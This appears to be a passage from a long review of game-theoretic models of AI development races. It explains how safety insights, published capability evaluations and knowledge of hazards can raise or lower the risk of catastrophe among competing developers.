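An improvement that lowers the risk of full deployment from 25% to 16% raises overall risk from 4% to 17% for the milder pair but lowers it from 27% to 17% for the hostile pair. Even when the risk of full deployment falls to 6%, the milder pair faces a higher overall risk than it did at 25%, when both states were too worried to deploy fully.

This is why safety improvements start to reduce total risk at lower levels of safety when enmity is high. States with an enmity of 0.6 deploy fully whenever the risk is below roughly 30%, so any further improvement makes the race safer. States with an enmity of 0.3 deploy fully only when the risk is below about 17%. The more hostile pair is still never safer than the milder one. In Stafford and colleagues' calculations, raising enmity either raises the minimum overall risk or leaves it unchanged.

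The proof that improvements can backfire covers only two tied states, and it requires partial deployment to be safe enough and the less capable version to have a moderate chance of working. The results for a race with a leader and a laggard come from numerical calculations over a wide range of values. The analysis covers only the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so states that fail to coordinate could do worse.

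Improvements can still backfire in versions of the game where a disaster harms only the state that causes it, where the third level of knowledge isn't perfectly safe, or where more than two states compete. In all these versions, the states learn at a fixed speed, which they can't increase by spending more on research.

Stafford and colleagues' main real-world example is fully autonomous weapons. They write that major military powers have held back from fielding these weapons because they fear that a machine without human oversight would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. A partial improvement in reliability could convince governments that the weapons are safe enough to use even though a large risk remains. They suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by making a less potent version safer, so that states prefer it to the riskier one.

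### When a capable laggard cuts corners

Much of the outcome in this game depends on the laggard. When both states can deploy the same simple version, a state at level 2 understands it well and faces only the partial risk. A state at level 1 faces the full risk, because that version is the most advanced one available to it. In another of the paper's illustrations, the partial risk is 1% and the full risk is 11%.

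A laggard accepts the higher risk only if it badly wants to avoid losing and the simple version has a reasonable chance of working. If both conditions hold, overall risk falls when the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely. If either condition fails, the laggard waits while it is behind, so catching up raises overall risk because two states deploy where at most one did before.

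Neither state takes any risk if enmity, *e*, is low enough. A tied state that waits still has an even chance of winning later, so winning now improves its prospects by only half of *e*. It therefore waits if *e* times the chance that the simple version ends the race is at most twice the partial risk. For example, if that chance is 10% and the partial risk is 1%, an enmity of 0.2 or less makes both states wait until one has mastered the technology.

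Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level don't need to cheat, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind the leaders may see a shortcut as the only way to win. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, human players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often.

A safety insight can create this kind of laggard. In the milder pair's race, the laggard waits as long as the risk of full deployment is above about 17%. Once an improvement lowers the risk below that level, the laggard starts to gamble, and the leader moves from partial to full deployment.

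### Imitation in a population of racers

States and companies may not calculate their best choices as carefully as these models assume. In evolutionary game theory, players instead copy others who are doing well, and strategies spread or die out as a result. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a race for AI supremacy.

Pairs of players race through development rounds toward a large prize. A safe player follows precautions, which take money and time. An unsafe player skips them and develops *s* times as fast, so it always beats a safe player. Two players of the same kind finish together and share the prize. With probability *p*, an unsafe winner suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

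The model has a simple solution when the prize is near and much larger than the earnings along the way. Payoffs here are measured in units of what each of two safe players earns per round. An unsafe player with a safe rival gets the whole prize instead of half, *s* times as fast, so its expected payoff is 2*s*(1 − *p*). Two unsafe players share the prize, so each has an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *p*). A safe player with an unsafe rival gets almost nothing.

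| Own play | Rival's play | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.45 | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.23 | 0.60 | 1.13 |

These payoffs are for *s* = 1.5. Players do better when everyone is safe than when everyone is unsafe if *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, that is, if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

The threshold is different in a large population where players copy success and occasionally experiment. There, the strategy that tends to take over is the one that earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe players, which game theorists call the risk-dominant strategy. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) give the derivation in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. Summed over one safe and one unsafe rival, safe play earns 1 + 0 and unsafe play earns 2*s*(1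 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*), so safe play spreads if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The two thresholds divide the possible races into three regions. At *s* = 1.5, the boundaries are risks of 0.33 and 0.78:

- In the compliance zone, where the risk is above 0.78, safe play is better for the players as a group and also spreads by imitation.
- In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, safe play is still better for the group, but unsafe play spreads.
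- In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe play is better for the group and also spreads.

Han and colleagues built the model to find out when regulation helps, but one can treat a safety insight as a fall in the risk, *p*. If an insight cuts *p* from 0.85 to 0.6, the population moves from safe to unsafe play. The chance of disaster in a typical race rises from almost zero to 60%, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.6. The move to unsafe play doesn't depend much on how the players learn. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe player earns more against either kind of rival, so players who calculated their best choices would also abandon safety.

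Larger insights help again. If an insight cuts the risk of disaster from 0.6 to 0.4, everyone still acts unsafely, but disasters become less frequent. Below 0.33, the players are better off than if they had all remained safe. This comparison counts only the players, however. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when racers share the losses from a disaster, but a 30% risk of a catastrophe that harmed the public would hardly be acceptable innovation.

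An insight that makes reckless development less dangerous can encourage it, but one that makes safety checks faster discourages it. Suppose faster checks reduce the speed advantage of unsafe play from 1.5 to 1.2. The upper boundary then falls from 0.78 to 0.72, so at a risk of 0.75 the population would switch from unsafe to safe play. Faster checks can't lower the boundary below 0.67, because even a tiny speed advantage is enough to win the whole prize.

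In Han and colleagues' simulations with 100 players, safe play dominates at a risk of 0.9 and unsafe play at 0.6, as the formulas predict. Adding players who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move doesn't change this. But safe play dominates even at a risk of 0.6 if the race is so long that players care more about their earnings along the way than about finishing first.

The results also depend on which players compete with each other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players in networks. If every player competes with the same number of neighbours on a grid, the three regions hardly change. If a few players have many more connections than the rest, as large firms active in many markets do, unsafe play becomes much less common. In an industry with a few very well-connected firms, the jump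 from safe to unsafe play is therefore probably less sharp than the formulas suggest.

### More resources for each firm

Improvements in developers' circumstances other than safety insights can also raise or lower risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability that AGI leads to catastrophe once it arrives.

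In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the probability of catastrophe when there are fewer than a critical number of firms and raises it when there are more.

The expected value of achieving AGI for a firm also changes sign at the critical size, from positive in smaller markets to negative in larger ones. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm with few rivals can use additional resources for safety as well as capability.

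In a crowded market, competition has pushed so much effort into speed that firms expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. They still race because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival, and staying in gives them a chance of winning. Firms have little reason to protect the outcome of a race they expect to end badly, which probably explains why they put a disproportionate share of any extra resources into speed.

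Unlike insights, resources don't change how much safety a developer gains by giving up a given amount of speed. The critical market size therefore can't show when an insight will raise total risk.

Intense competition has opposite effects in the two-version example and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In the two-version example, fierce rivalry makes an insight more likely to reduce risk, because hostile developers already deploy the powerful system and can't become more reckless. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, crowding makes additional resources more dangerous, because firms can always use them to move faster. Whether intense competition makes an improvement safer or more dangerous thus depends partly on whether developers are already taking as much risk as they can.

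### How likely an increase is in practice

In the safety-performance tradeoff model, total risk rises only if the insight improves safety at all levels of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and therefore considers an increase highly unlikely in practice. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also helped create the tradeoff model. The models' results differ because they represent developers' choices and the contest between developers differently.

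How much the insight raises risk depends partly on how many versions developers can choose from. Suppose the two-version example also has an intermediate system with *e* = 0.5, which beats the modest system, loses to the powerful one and has a quarter of the powerful system's risk. At *d* = 0.4, both developers choose the intermediate system, and total risk is 19% instead of zero. After the insight cuts *d* to 0.2, both choose the powerful system and total risk is 36%, the same as with two versions. The insight therefore raises total risk by 17 percentage points instead of 36, because the developers were already taking some risk.

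The effect of an insight also depends on how reliably the more powerful system wins. Suppose there are again only two versions, but the powerful system beats the modest one just 70% of the time. At *d* = 0.2, both developers then stay with modest systems, and the insight does no harm. They don't switch until *d* falls to about 0.12, when total risk jumps to about 22%, compared with a jump to 44% if the powerful system is certain to win.

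A safety insight can still raise total risk when developers can choose any level of performance, as they can in the θ example. There, each developer's chance of winning depends on its share of total performance, whereas the formula from Emery and colleagues uses the difference in performance. The table compares the two rules in the θ example for *e* = 0.5, with decisiveness set to 2 in the second.

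| Safety knowledge θ | Total risk if the share of performance matters | Total risk if the difference in performance matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 17% | 17% |

Under the share rule, an extra unit of performance matters less once both developers have a lot of it, whereas under the difference rule, a lead of 0.1 is equally useful whether both systems are weak or powerful. A safety insight makes each extra unit less dangerous without making it less useful for winning, so the developers accept more total risk until they reach the ceiling at θ = 3.

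To raise total risk, the insight also has to help at every level of performance, according to Modeling Cooperation. Suppose that at θ = 2.5 researchers instead make the first 0.25 of performance free of risk and leave the danger of each further unit unchanged. Under the difference rule, both developers then raise their performance by 0.25, and total risk stays at 20%.

It is hard to say which rule fits AI better, because it depends on how one measures performance. The share rule is a difference rule with performance measured on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies performance by a fixed amount. If a fixed lead on some scale always gives the same advantage, the remaining question is how quickly risk grows along that scale. Nobody has measured this for the most dangerous systems.

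For total risk to increase, developers must be avoiding an option because it is more dangerous. The insight must also be large enough to change their minds but too small to make the option safe. Commercial AI developers can usually adjust many things by degrees, such as how much a system may do without approval or which customers can use it. This makes a sudden jump less likely, so Modeling Cooperation's judgment seems reasonable for gradual improvements to commercial products.

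This argument is less convincing for decisions that are closer to a yes-or-no choice. Stafford and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal that the United States consider a fully automated system to detect a nuclear attack and launch a retaliatory strike. A country without such a system runs no risk from its errors. An insight that made the system much more reliable, though still fallible, could persuade one nuclear power to build it and its rivals to follow.

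## Models of what developers know about each other's capabilities

The models of safety insights above mostly assume that developers know how capable their rivals are. Real developers often have to guess, and a published test result can change their guesses. This could make a race safer or more dangerous, because a developer that learns it has a long lead can take more care, while one that learns it is level with a rival has a reason to skimp on safety.

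Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2013 that more knowledge about capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager replied that making capabilities public raises risk only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Their article, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the peer-reviewed version of the 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues.

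### How much safety a leader can afford

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a fixed capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' systems do no harm. As before, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

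Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. The laggard therefore compares two payoffs:

- If it undercuts the leader, it wins and gets just under *s* − Δ.
- If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.

Undercutting pays if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

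*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*),

that is, Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table applies it to a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% |

With *e* = 0.5, a leader that raised its safety from 40% to 60% would lose the race, because the laggard would get 0.3 by accepting defeat but almost 0.4 by cutting its own safety to just under 40%. The leader takes a 60% risk to prevent this, even though the laggard never wins in equilibrium.

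If the teams are equally capable, the formula gives a safety of zero at any enmity above zero. Disaster is then certain, even if the teams hardly mind losing to each other. This extreme result depends on the assumption that a team with even the slightest advantage in performance always wins.

### Why more knowledge can raise risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In each, every capability between 0 and some maximum, μ (mu), is equally likely. A high μ means that capability matters more than corner-cutting, because a team can gain at most 1 by giving up all its safety. With two teams, the conditions work as follows:

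- When nobody knows any capability, including its own, both teams choose the same safety. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s*. The cut also makes the team's system less safe in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(2*e*).
- When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). Strong teams expect to win and are careful, while weak teams gamble.
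- When everyone knows all capabilities, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, as above.

In all three conditions, safety can't exceed 1. The next table shows the average risk for two teams with μ = 2.

| Enmity *e* | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |

Uninformed teams are the safest because each weighs a cut in safety against its average prospects. When teams know their own capability, the weak ones know they will probably lose unless they cut corners, and the strong ones give up some of their lead to be safer. Both responses bring the teams' performances closer together, which makes a small cut in safety more likely to change the winner. Every team therefore ends up less careful than it would have been without this knowledge, or at best equally careful.

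When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams being closely matched. When teams know only their own, it comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if its rival is weak too. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched. With *e* = 1, doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 33% to 8% when teams know only their own capability, but only from 42% to 23% when they know everyone's.

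The last row of the table is an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also note. When enmity is low, even a modest lead is enough to make the leader fully safe, so public information can reduce risk. With μ = 2, this happens when *e* is below about 0.29. More generally, once μ is at least 1 + *e*, their formulas make public information the riskier condition if μ > ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*). (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a cube in place of the first square, which appears to be a mistake.)

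Public information is also more dangerous when there are more teams, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27% when all capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 5% to 4%, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be weak.

### When luck also decides the race

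In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. They argue that this is because nobody knows exactly what it takes to win. The Soviet Union, for example, discovered before Enrico Fermi that graphite could moderate a nuclear reaction, but failed to use the discovery in its own program.

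Emery-Xu and colleagues' model keeps Armstrong and colleagues' other assumptions but lets the weaker performer win by luck, using the formula with decisiveness, *m*, introduced at the start. As *m* grows without limit, their model becomes Armstrong and colleagues'. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of formula in a model of a moratorium on superintelligence.

When two developers are exactly level, their safety depends on how much luck affects the race. A small cut in safety raises a developer's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut. Balancing this gain against the added danger, as before, gives *s* = 2/(*me*). With *e* = 0.9, the developers are completely safe at *m* = 2, 44% safe at *m* = 5 and 22% safe at *m* = 10. Their safety falls to zero only in a perfectly decisive race.

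When capabilities become public, rivals that turn out to be far apart cut fewer corners on safety, because the laggard has little hope of catching up that way. Rivals that turn out to be close cut more corners, because a small advantage could be enough to win. The next table shows approximate risks, calculated with the article's formulas for the case in its main comparison (*e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44).

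| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 6 | 65% | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 10 | 73% | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| 20 | 88% | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both cases.

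The reversal occurs because higher decisiveness sharply increases the risk between close rivals and somewhat reduces it between distant ones. With public capabilities, raising *m* from 3 to 20 increases the risk from 26% to 89% for exactly level developers and reduces it from 9% to 4% for a pair with a capability gap of 1.

Developers that know only their own capability can't respond in this way. At *m* = 3, a developer with a capability close to zero still cuts its safety to about 44%, since its rival might be just as weak. If the rival is in fact strong, the weak developer usually loses anyway but sometimes wins by luck, and it would not have taken this gamble if capabilities had been published.

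An *m* of 6 isn't especially high. The average capability gap in this example is 0.48, and a performance lead of that size would win about 95% of the time. In this model, then, public information can be dangerous even when the smallest lead doesn't guarantee a win. In this example, the danger disappears when the smallest lead does guarantee a win, partly because a careless laggard can no longer win by luck. But that result depends on the value of μ. In the example above with *e* = 1 and μ = 4, where the leader always wins, public information nearly triples the risk.

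The relaxing effect isn't universal. In Stafford and colleagues' game, a very hostile laggard may gamble because it is behind. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, laggards give up risky shortcuts when these wouldn't let them catch up, but this result requires that the laggard judge its chances realistically and that the race end once somebody wins.

### When a loser's system can cause harm

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The loser might run dangerous tests during the race or deploy its own system. Here, overall safety is a weighted average of both developers' safety, with weight γ (gamma) on the winner's. Only the winner's safety matters when γ = 1, as before, while both developers' safety matters equally when γ = 0.5.

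Risk rises as the loser's share grows. When no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety is the earlier level multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*). With *e* = 0.9 and equal shares, this factor is 0.55, and at *m* = 10 the risk rises from 11% to 51%.

The main reason is that a developer gets less benefit from its own caution. If it wins, half the danger now comes from its rival's system, which it doesn't control. Its caution still reduces the danger if it loses, but a hostile developer cares little whether its rival's victory is safe. Safety becomes a public good, like cutting carbon emissions, and each developer is tempted to leave the effort to the other.

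When developers know their own capabilities, giving more weight to losers' systems also adds to the danger because losers tend to be weaker developers, which invest less in safety. But if enmity is below its maximum, the loser's share makes the weakest developers more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose. In the article's simulations, the effects that raise risk are stronger, whether or not capabilities are public.

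With a weighted average, any added caution helps a little, whereas in Polborn's model only the least restricted system matters. The average suits harms that add up across systems, such as many separate accidents, while Polborn's rule suits a single catastrophe that any one system could trigger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers of the race can cause a disaster, governments should pay more attention to highly capable developers and give them reasons not to shirk on safety, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

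### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical races. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles without showing that he had them. The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the true count, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. On this account, openness could have prevented a dangerous race between rivals whose capabilities were far apart.

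False beliefs may have started the race in this example, but they can't explain why it continued. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so nearly all of the buildup came after it had discovered its lead.

The space race illustrates the opposite effect. President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority for the American satellite program until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then rushed, and its first launch attempt failed in December before another succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons program secret and built six weapons without prompting its rivals to race. These cases make both effects plausible but don't show how large either one is, because there is only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, and the states differed in many other ways.

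The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long a bomb would take. Spending on the project rose steeply, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that safety received relatively less attention. If races usually develop like this, openness is most helpful early on and can become harmful as the goal gets closer.

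### Publishing capability evaluations

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. When a developer publishes the results, its rivals learn roughly how capable it is. In the models, this moves developers from knowing only their own capability toward knowing everyone's. In the table above, that change lowers risk by about 10 percentage points at *m* = 3 and raises it by about 6 at *m* = 20.

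Developers learning their own capability has a much larger effect, raising the risk at *m* = 3 from zero to 28%. This is not a good reason to avoid testing one's own systems, because a test in the model shows only how strong a system is, while a real evaluation may also show that the system is dangerous while there is still time to fix it.

Whether publication helps depends heavily on how decisive the race is, and AI developers may disagree about that. A commercial lead that rivals can erase within months is not decisive in the model's sense, since the developer that is behind today can still win most of what it wants. A lead could be decisive if it allowed a developer to automate its own research and pull further ahead. Developers' beliefs about the race matter as much as the facts, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make developers cut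 corners.

The gap between the developers also matters, but the averages in the table hide it. If decisiveness is high, publishing results is reassuring when they reveal a wide gap and dangerous when they reveal a near tie. If a developer or regulator published only the reassuring results, rivals would soon learn to treat silence as a sign that the race was close. It is therefore better to set a standing rule on publication than to decide case by case.

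The effect of publishing capability results depends on what competitors already believe. Results for an unreleased system reveal much more than results for a publicly available one, which competitors can test themselves. Publication does the most good when it corrects competitors' exaggerated fears about the developer, as an honest Soviet missile count might have done. Competitors have to believe the results for this to work, so an independent evaluator's report is more useful than the developer's own announcement.

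Published results might also help laggards catch up by showing them what is possible. The models don't include this, because each developer's capability is fixed. They also don't let developers spy on each other or decide what to disclose. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which players very often stole model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or algorithmic secrets, and frequently caught their victims by surprise. A developer that relies on secrecy to avoid a close race may therefore already be in one because of a theft it hasn't noticed.

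Knowing everyone's position may also make it easier to agree on restraint, and this benefit could outweigh the danger of a near tie. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model a pact under which the winner gives a fixed share of any enormous profits to good causes. The pact narrows the gap between winning and losing, so developers compete less fiercely, but it takes effect only if every developer joins.

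In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 40%. If developers regard a donation to the chosen causes as 30% as bad as a disaster, a pledge of about 68% of the profits makes the leader fully safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.80, even though it gives most of the prize away, and the laggard gains as well.

Bova and colleagues find that firms are often more willing to join such a pact when they know everyone's capabilities than when they know none. A leader that knows a rival is close behind can tell how much danger the pact would remove, and the firms can set the pledge no higher than necessary. In very dangerous races, however, uninformed firms are sometimes more willing to join. These results assume that the winner would keep its promise, which may be hard to enforce against a company that has just become extremely powerful.

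Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying too much on any single model, including their own. Still, the case for publishing evaluations of released systems seems fairly strong, because customers and regulators benefit from them and rivals learn little that they couldn't find out anyway. For unreleased systems, the case depends on whether a small lead could be decisive and how many developers are close to the front.

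Developers could show those results to a government or an independent evaluator without showing them to competitors. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* likewise suggests that mandatory transparency could be valuable even if only officials saw the information. But disclosing results privately wouldn't reassure a rival that fears it is falling behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding internal capabilities until deployment also makes it harder for firms to hold back together.

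## Models of how knowledge of the danger changes the pace of development

A developer that learns its technology is more dangerous than it thought has a reason to slow down. Whether it does depends on what it expects its rivals to do, because a rival that does not slow down can take the market and may cause a disaster anyway. Most economists who model this problem treat the danger as known and work out how behaviour changes with its size, so their results are indirect evidence of how developers respond to new information about risk.

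### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, where one unit is a year's progress at full speed. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, regardless of what the firms do.

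There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, with hazard rate λ. A firm that has overshot the threshold remains in danger even if it pauses, until safety catches up.

A firm's own full-speed development raises its profits at a rate α per year, and its rival's development lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. Development costs nothing. When weighing the harm from a disaster, the firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to society.

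Suppose that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and that both firms start on it with equal capabilities. Profits that grow at rate *x*, with a discount rate *r* and a hazard λ, are worth 1/(*r* + λ − *x*) times their current annual level. The firms can then compare two futures:

- If both pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk and are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).
- If both race, profits grow at α − β under the hazard and are worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

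Pacing is worth more to both firms if

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. If α − β = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, profits grow by 10% a year under racing and 5% under pacing, so pacing is better if the hazard exceeds 5% a year. If *g* = 0.8, pacing lowers growth by only two percentage points, so it is better if the hazard exceeds 2% a year. The comparison does not depend on the discount rate.

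### Why a better joint outcome may not be an equilibrium

Two firms can both race even if each would prefer that they both pace. The table shows the value of a firm's profits, in years of current profit, if each firm must choose one speed and keep it forever. It assumes *g* = 0.5, α = 0.2, β = 0.1, a hazard of 7% and a discount rate of 15%.

| Own speed | Rival's speed | Value of own profits |
|---|---|---|
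| Pace | Pace | 10.0 |
| Race | Pace | 14.3 |
| Pace | Race | 4.5 |
| Race | Race | 8.3 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 8.3 instead of the 10 they would get if both paced. A firm that paces alone does worst, because it falls behind while its rival still exposes it to the hazard.

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the firms can avoid this trap because they see each other's progress instantly. Under the strategy that sustains pacing, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. If one firm starts racing, the other follows immediately, so the first firm gets 8.3 from mutual racing instead of the 14.3 it would get from a growing lead. With instant observation, pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at exactly the hazard where it becomes the better joint outcome.

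Racing is still an equilibrium at that point. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens has little reason to slow down. Even if it has a lead and can drop back to the safety threshold for a while, doing so gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, and its rival's progress keeps eroding its profits. It would slow down only if the hazard exceeded (1 − *g*)α, which is 10% in the example. The model therefore has three regions, shown here for α = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

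| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Only racing | Racing and pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 5% | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| 0.8 | Below 2% | 2% to 4% | Above 4% |
| 0.9 | Below 1% | 1% to 2% | Above 2% |

The middle region has a width of (1 − *g*)β, so it is widest when firms hurt each other's profits most. In this region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

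The regions apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Strategies that also depend on the past could lead to other outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh rule out those outcomes when risk is low only if firms discount the future heavily. With the numbers above, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 50% a year. Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe, because in part of the middle region they could earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing.

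### What news about the hazard could do

Suppose both firms in the example believe the hazard is 3% a year, and then a study convinces them that it is 7%. They move from a region where only racing is an equilibrium to one where pacing is also an equilibrium. If the study instead convinces them that the hazard is 12%, they move to the region where only pacing is. Evidence of a lower hazard would move them in the opposite direction.

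This reading is an inference, because the firms in the model know the hazard from the start. It seems reasonable if both firms receive the news, believe it and know that the other does too. A firm that believes the hazard is 7% faces the same choices whether it has always believed this or just learned it. But in the middle region, firms that are used to racing could read the same study and keep racing, because each still expects the other to.

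Firms may also learn of the danger too late. Those already above the threshold have to wait for safety to catch up, and they face the hazard and forgo growth while they wait. At a hazard of 7%, two equally capable firms in the example would accept a pause of up to about 20 months, which is long enough if they are less than ten months of full-speed development above the threshold. If they are further above it, they prefer to keep racing. At a hazard of 9%, they would wait almost three years.

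*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same two economists, allows a comparison between risk information and a safety insight. In this model, a firm that stops can't start again, and the hazard comes from advancing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm can see when the other stops, the two firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a ceiling. At that ceiling, the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit a firm would get by moving ahead of an equally advanced rival that stood still.

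A higher hazard lowers both limits. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of technology, and the ceiling is at 3.5 units. If the hazard starts at 0.4, the ceiling falls to 1.7. The table shows the probability of disaster if the firms reach the ceiling. In the first row, both firms believe the hazard is half its true level.

| Actual starting hazard | Starting hazard the firms believe in | Where they stop | Probability of disaster |
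|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |

Correcting the firms' mistake cuts the risk by a third (first row to second). A safety insight that then halves the hazard raises the risk to 78% (second row to third). The firms stop when the next step becomes too dangerous, and the insight lets them take more steps before that happens, each with some risk. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why risk information can be valuable even in a race where a safety insight increases the risk.

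### Why faster safety progress favours restraint here

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. This seems to contradict the contest models, in which developers can respond to a safety insight by raising performance enough to cancel the safety gain.

Much of the difference comes from how safety progress affects risk. A proportional insight makes every further step less dangerous, while safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's model raises the level of capability that carries no risk. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a firm gives up less by staying within that level, but with a constant hazard, a firm that goes beyond it is no safer. This resembles the insight in the contest example that made some performance free of risk.

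An insight that lowered the hazard firms face above the threshold would favour racing in this model too. If it cut the hazard from 7% to 4% a year at *g* = 0.5, pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. Two firms that had been pacing without risk would start to race, and their chance of a disaster within ten years would rise from zero to 33%.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms also choose a speed repeatedly, instead of choosing a single level of performance as firms do in the contest. If a breakthrough suddenly raised the safety threshold by as much as a firm can develop in a year, pacing firms at *g* = 0.5 would race for two years until they caught up with the threshold, and then slow down again. They would turn the whole breakthrough into capability, as in the contest, but would run no risk in doing so.

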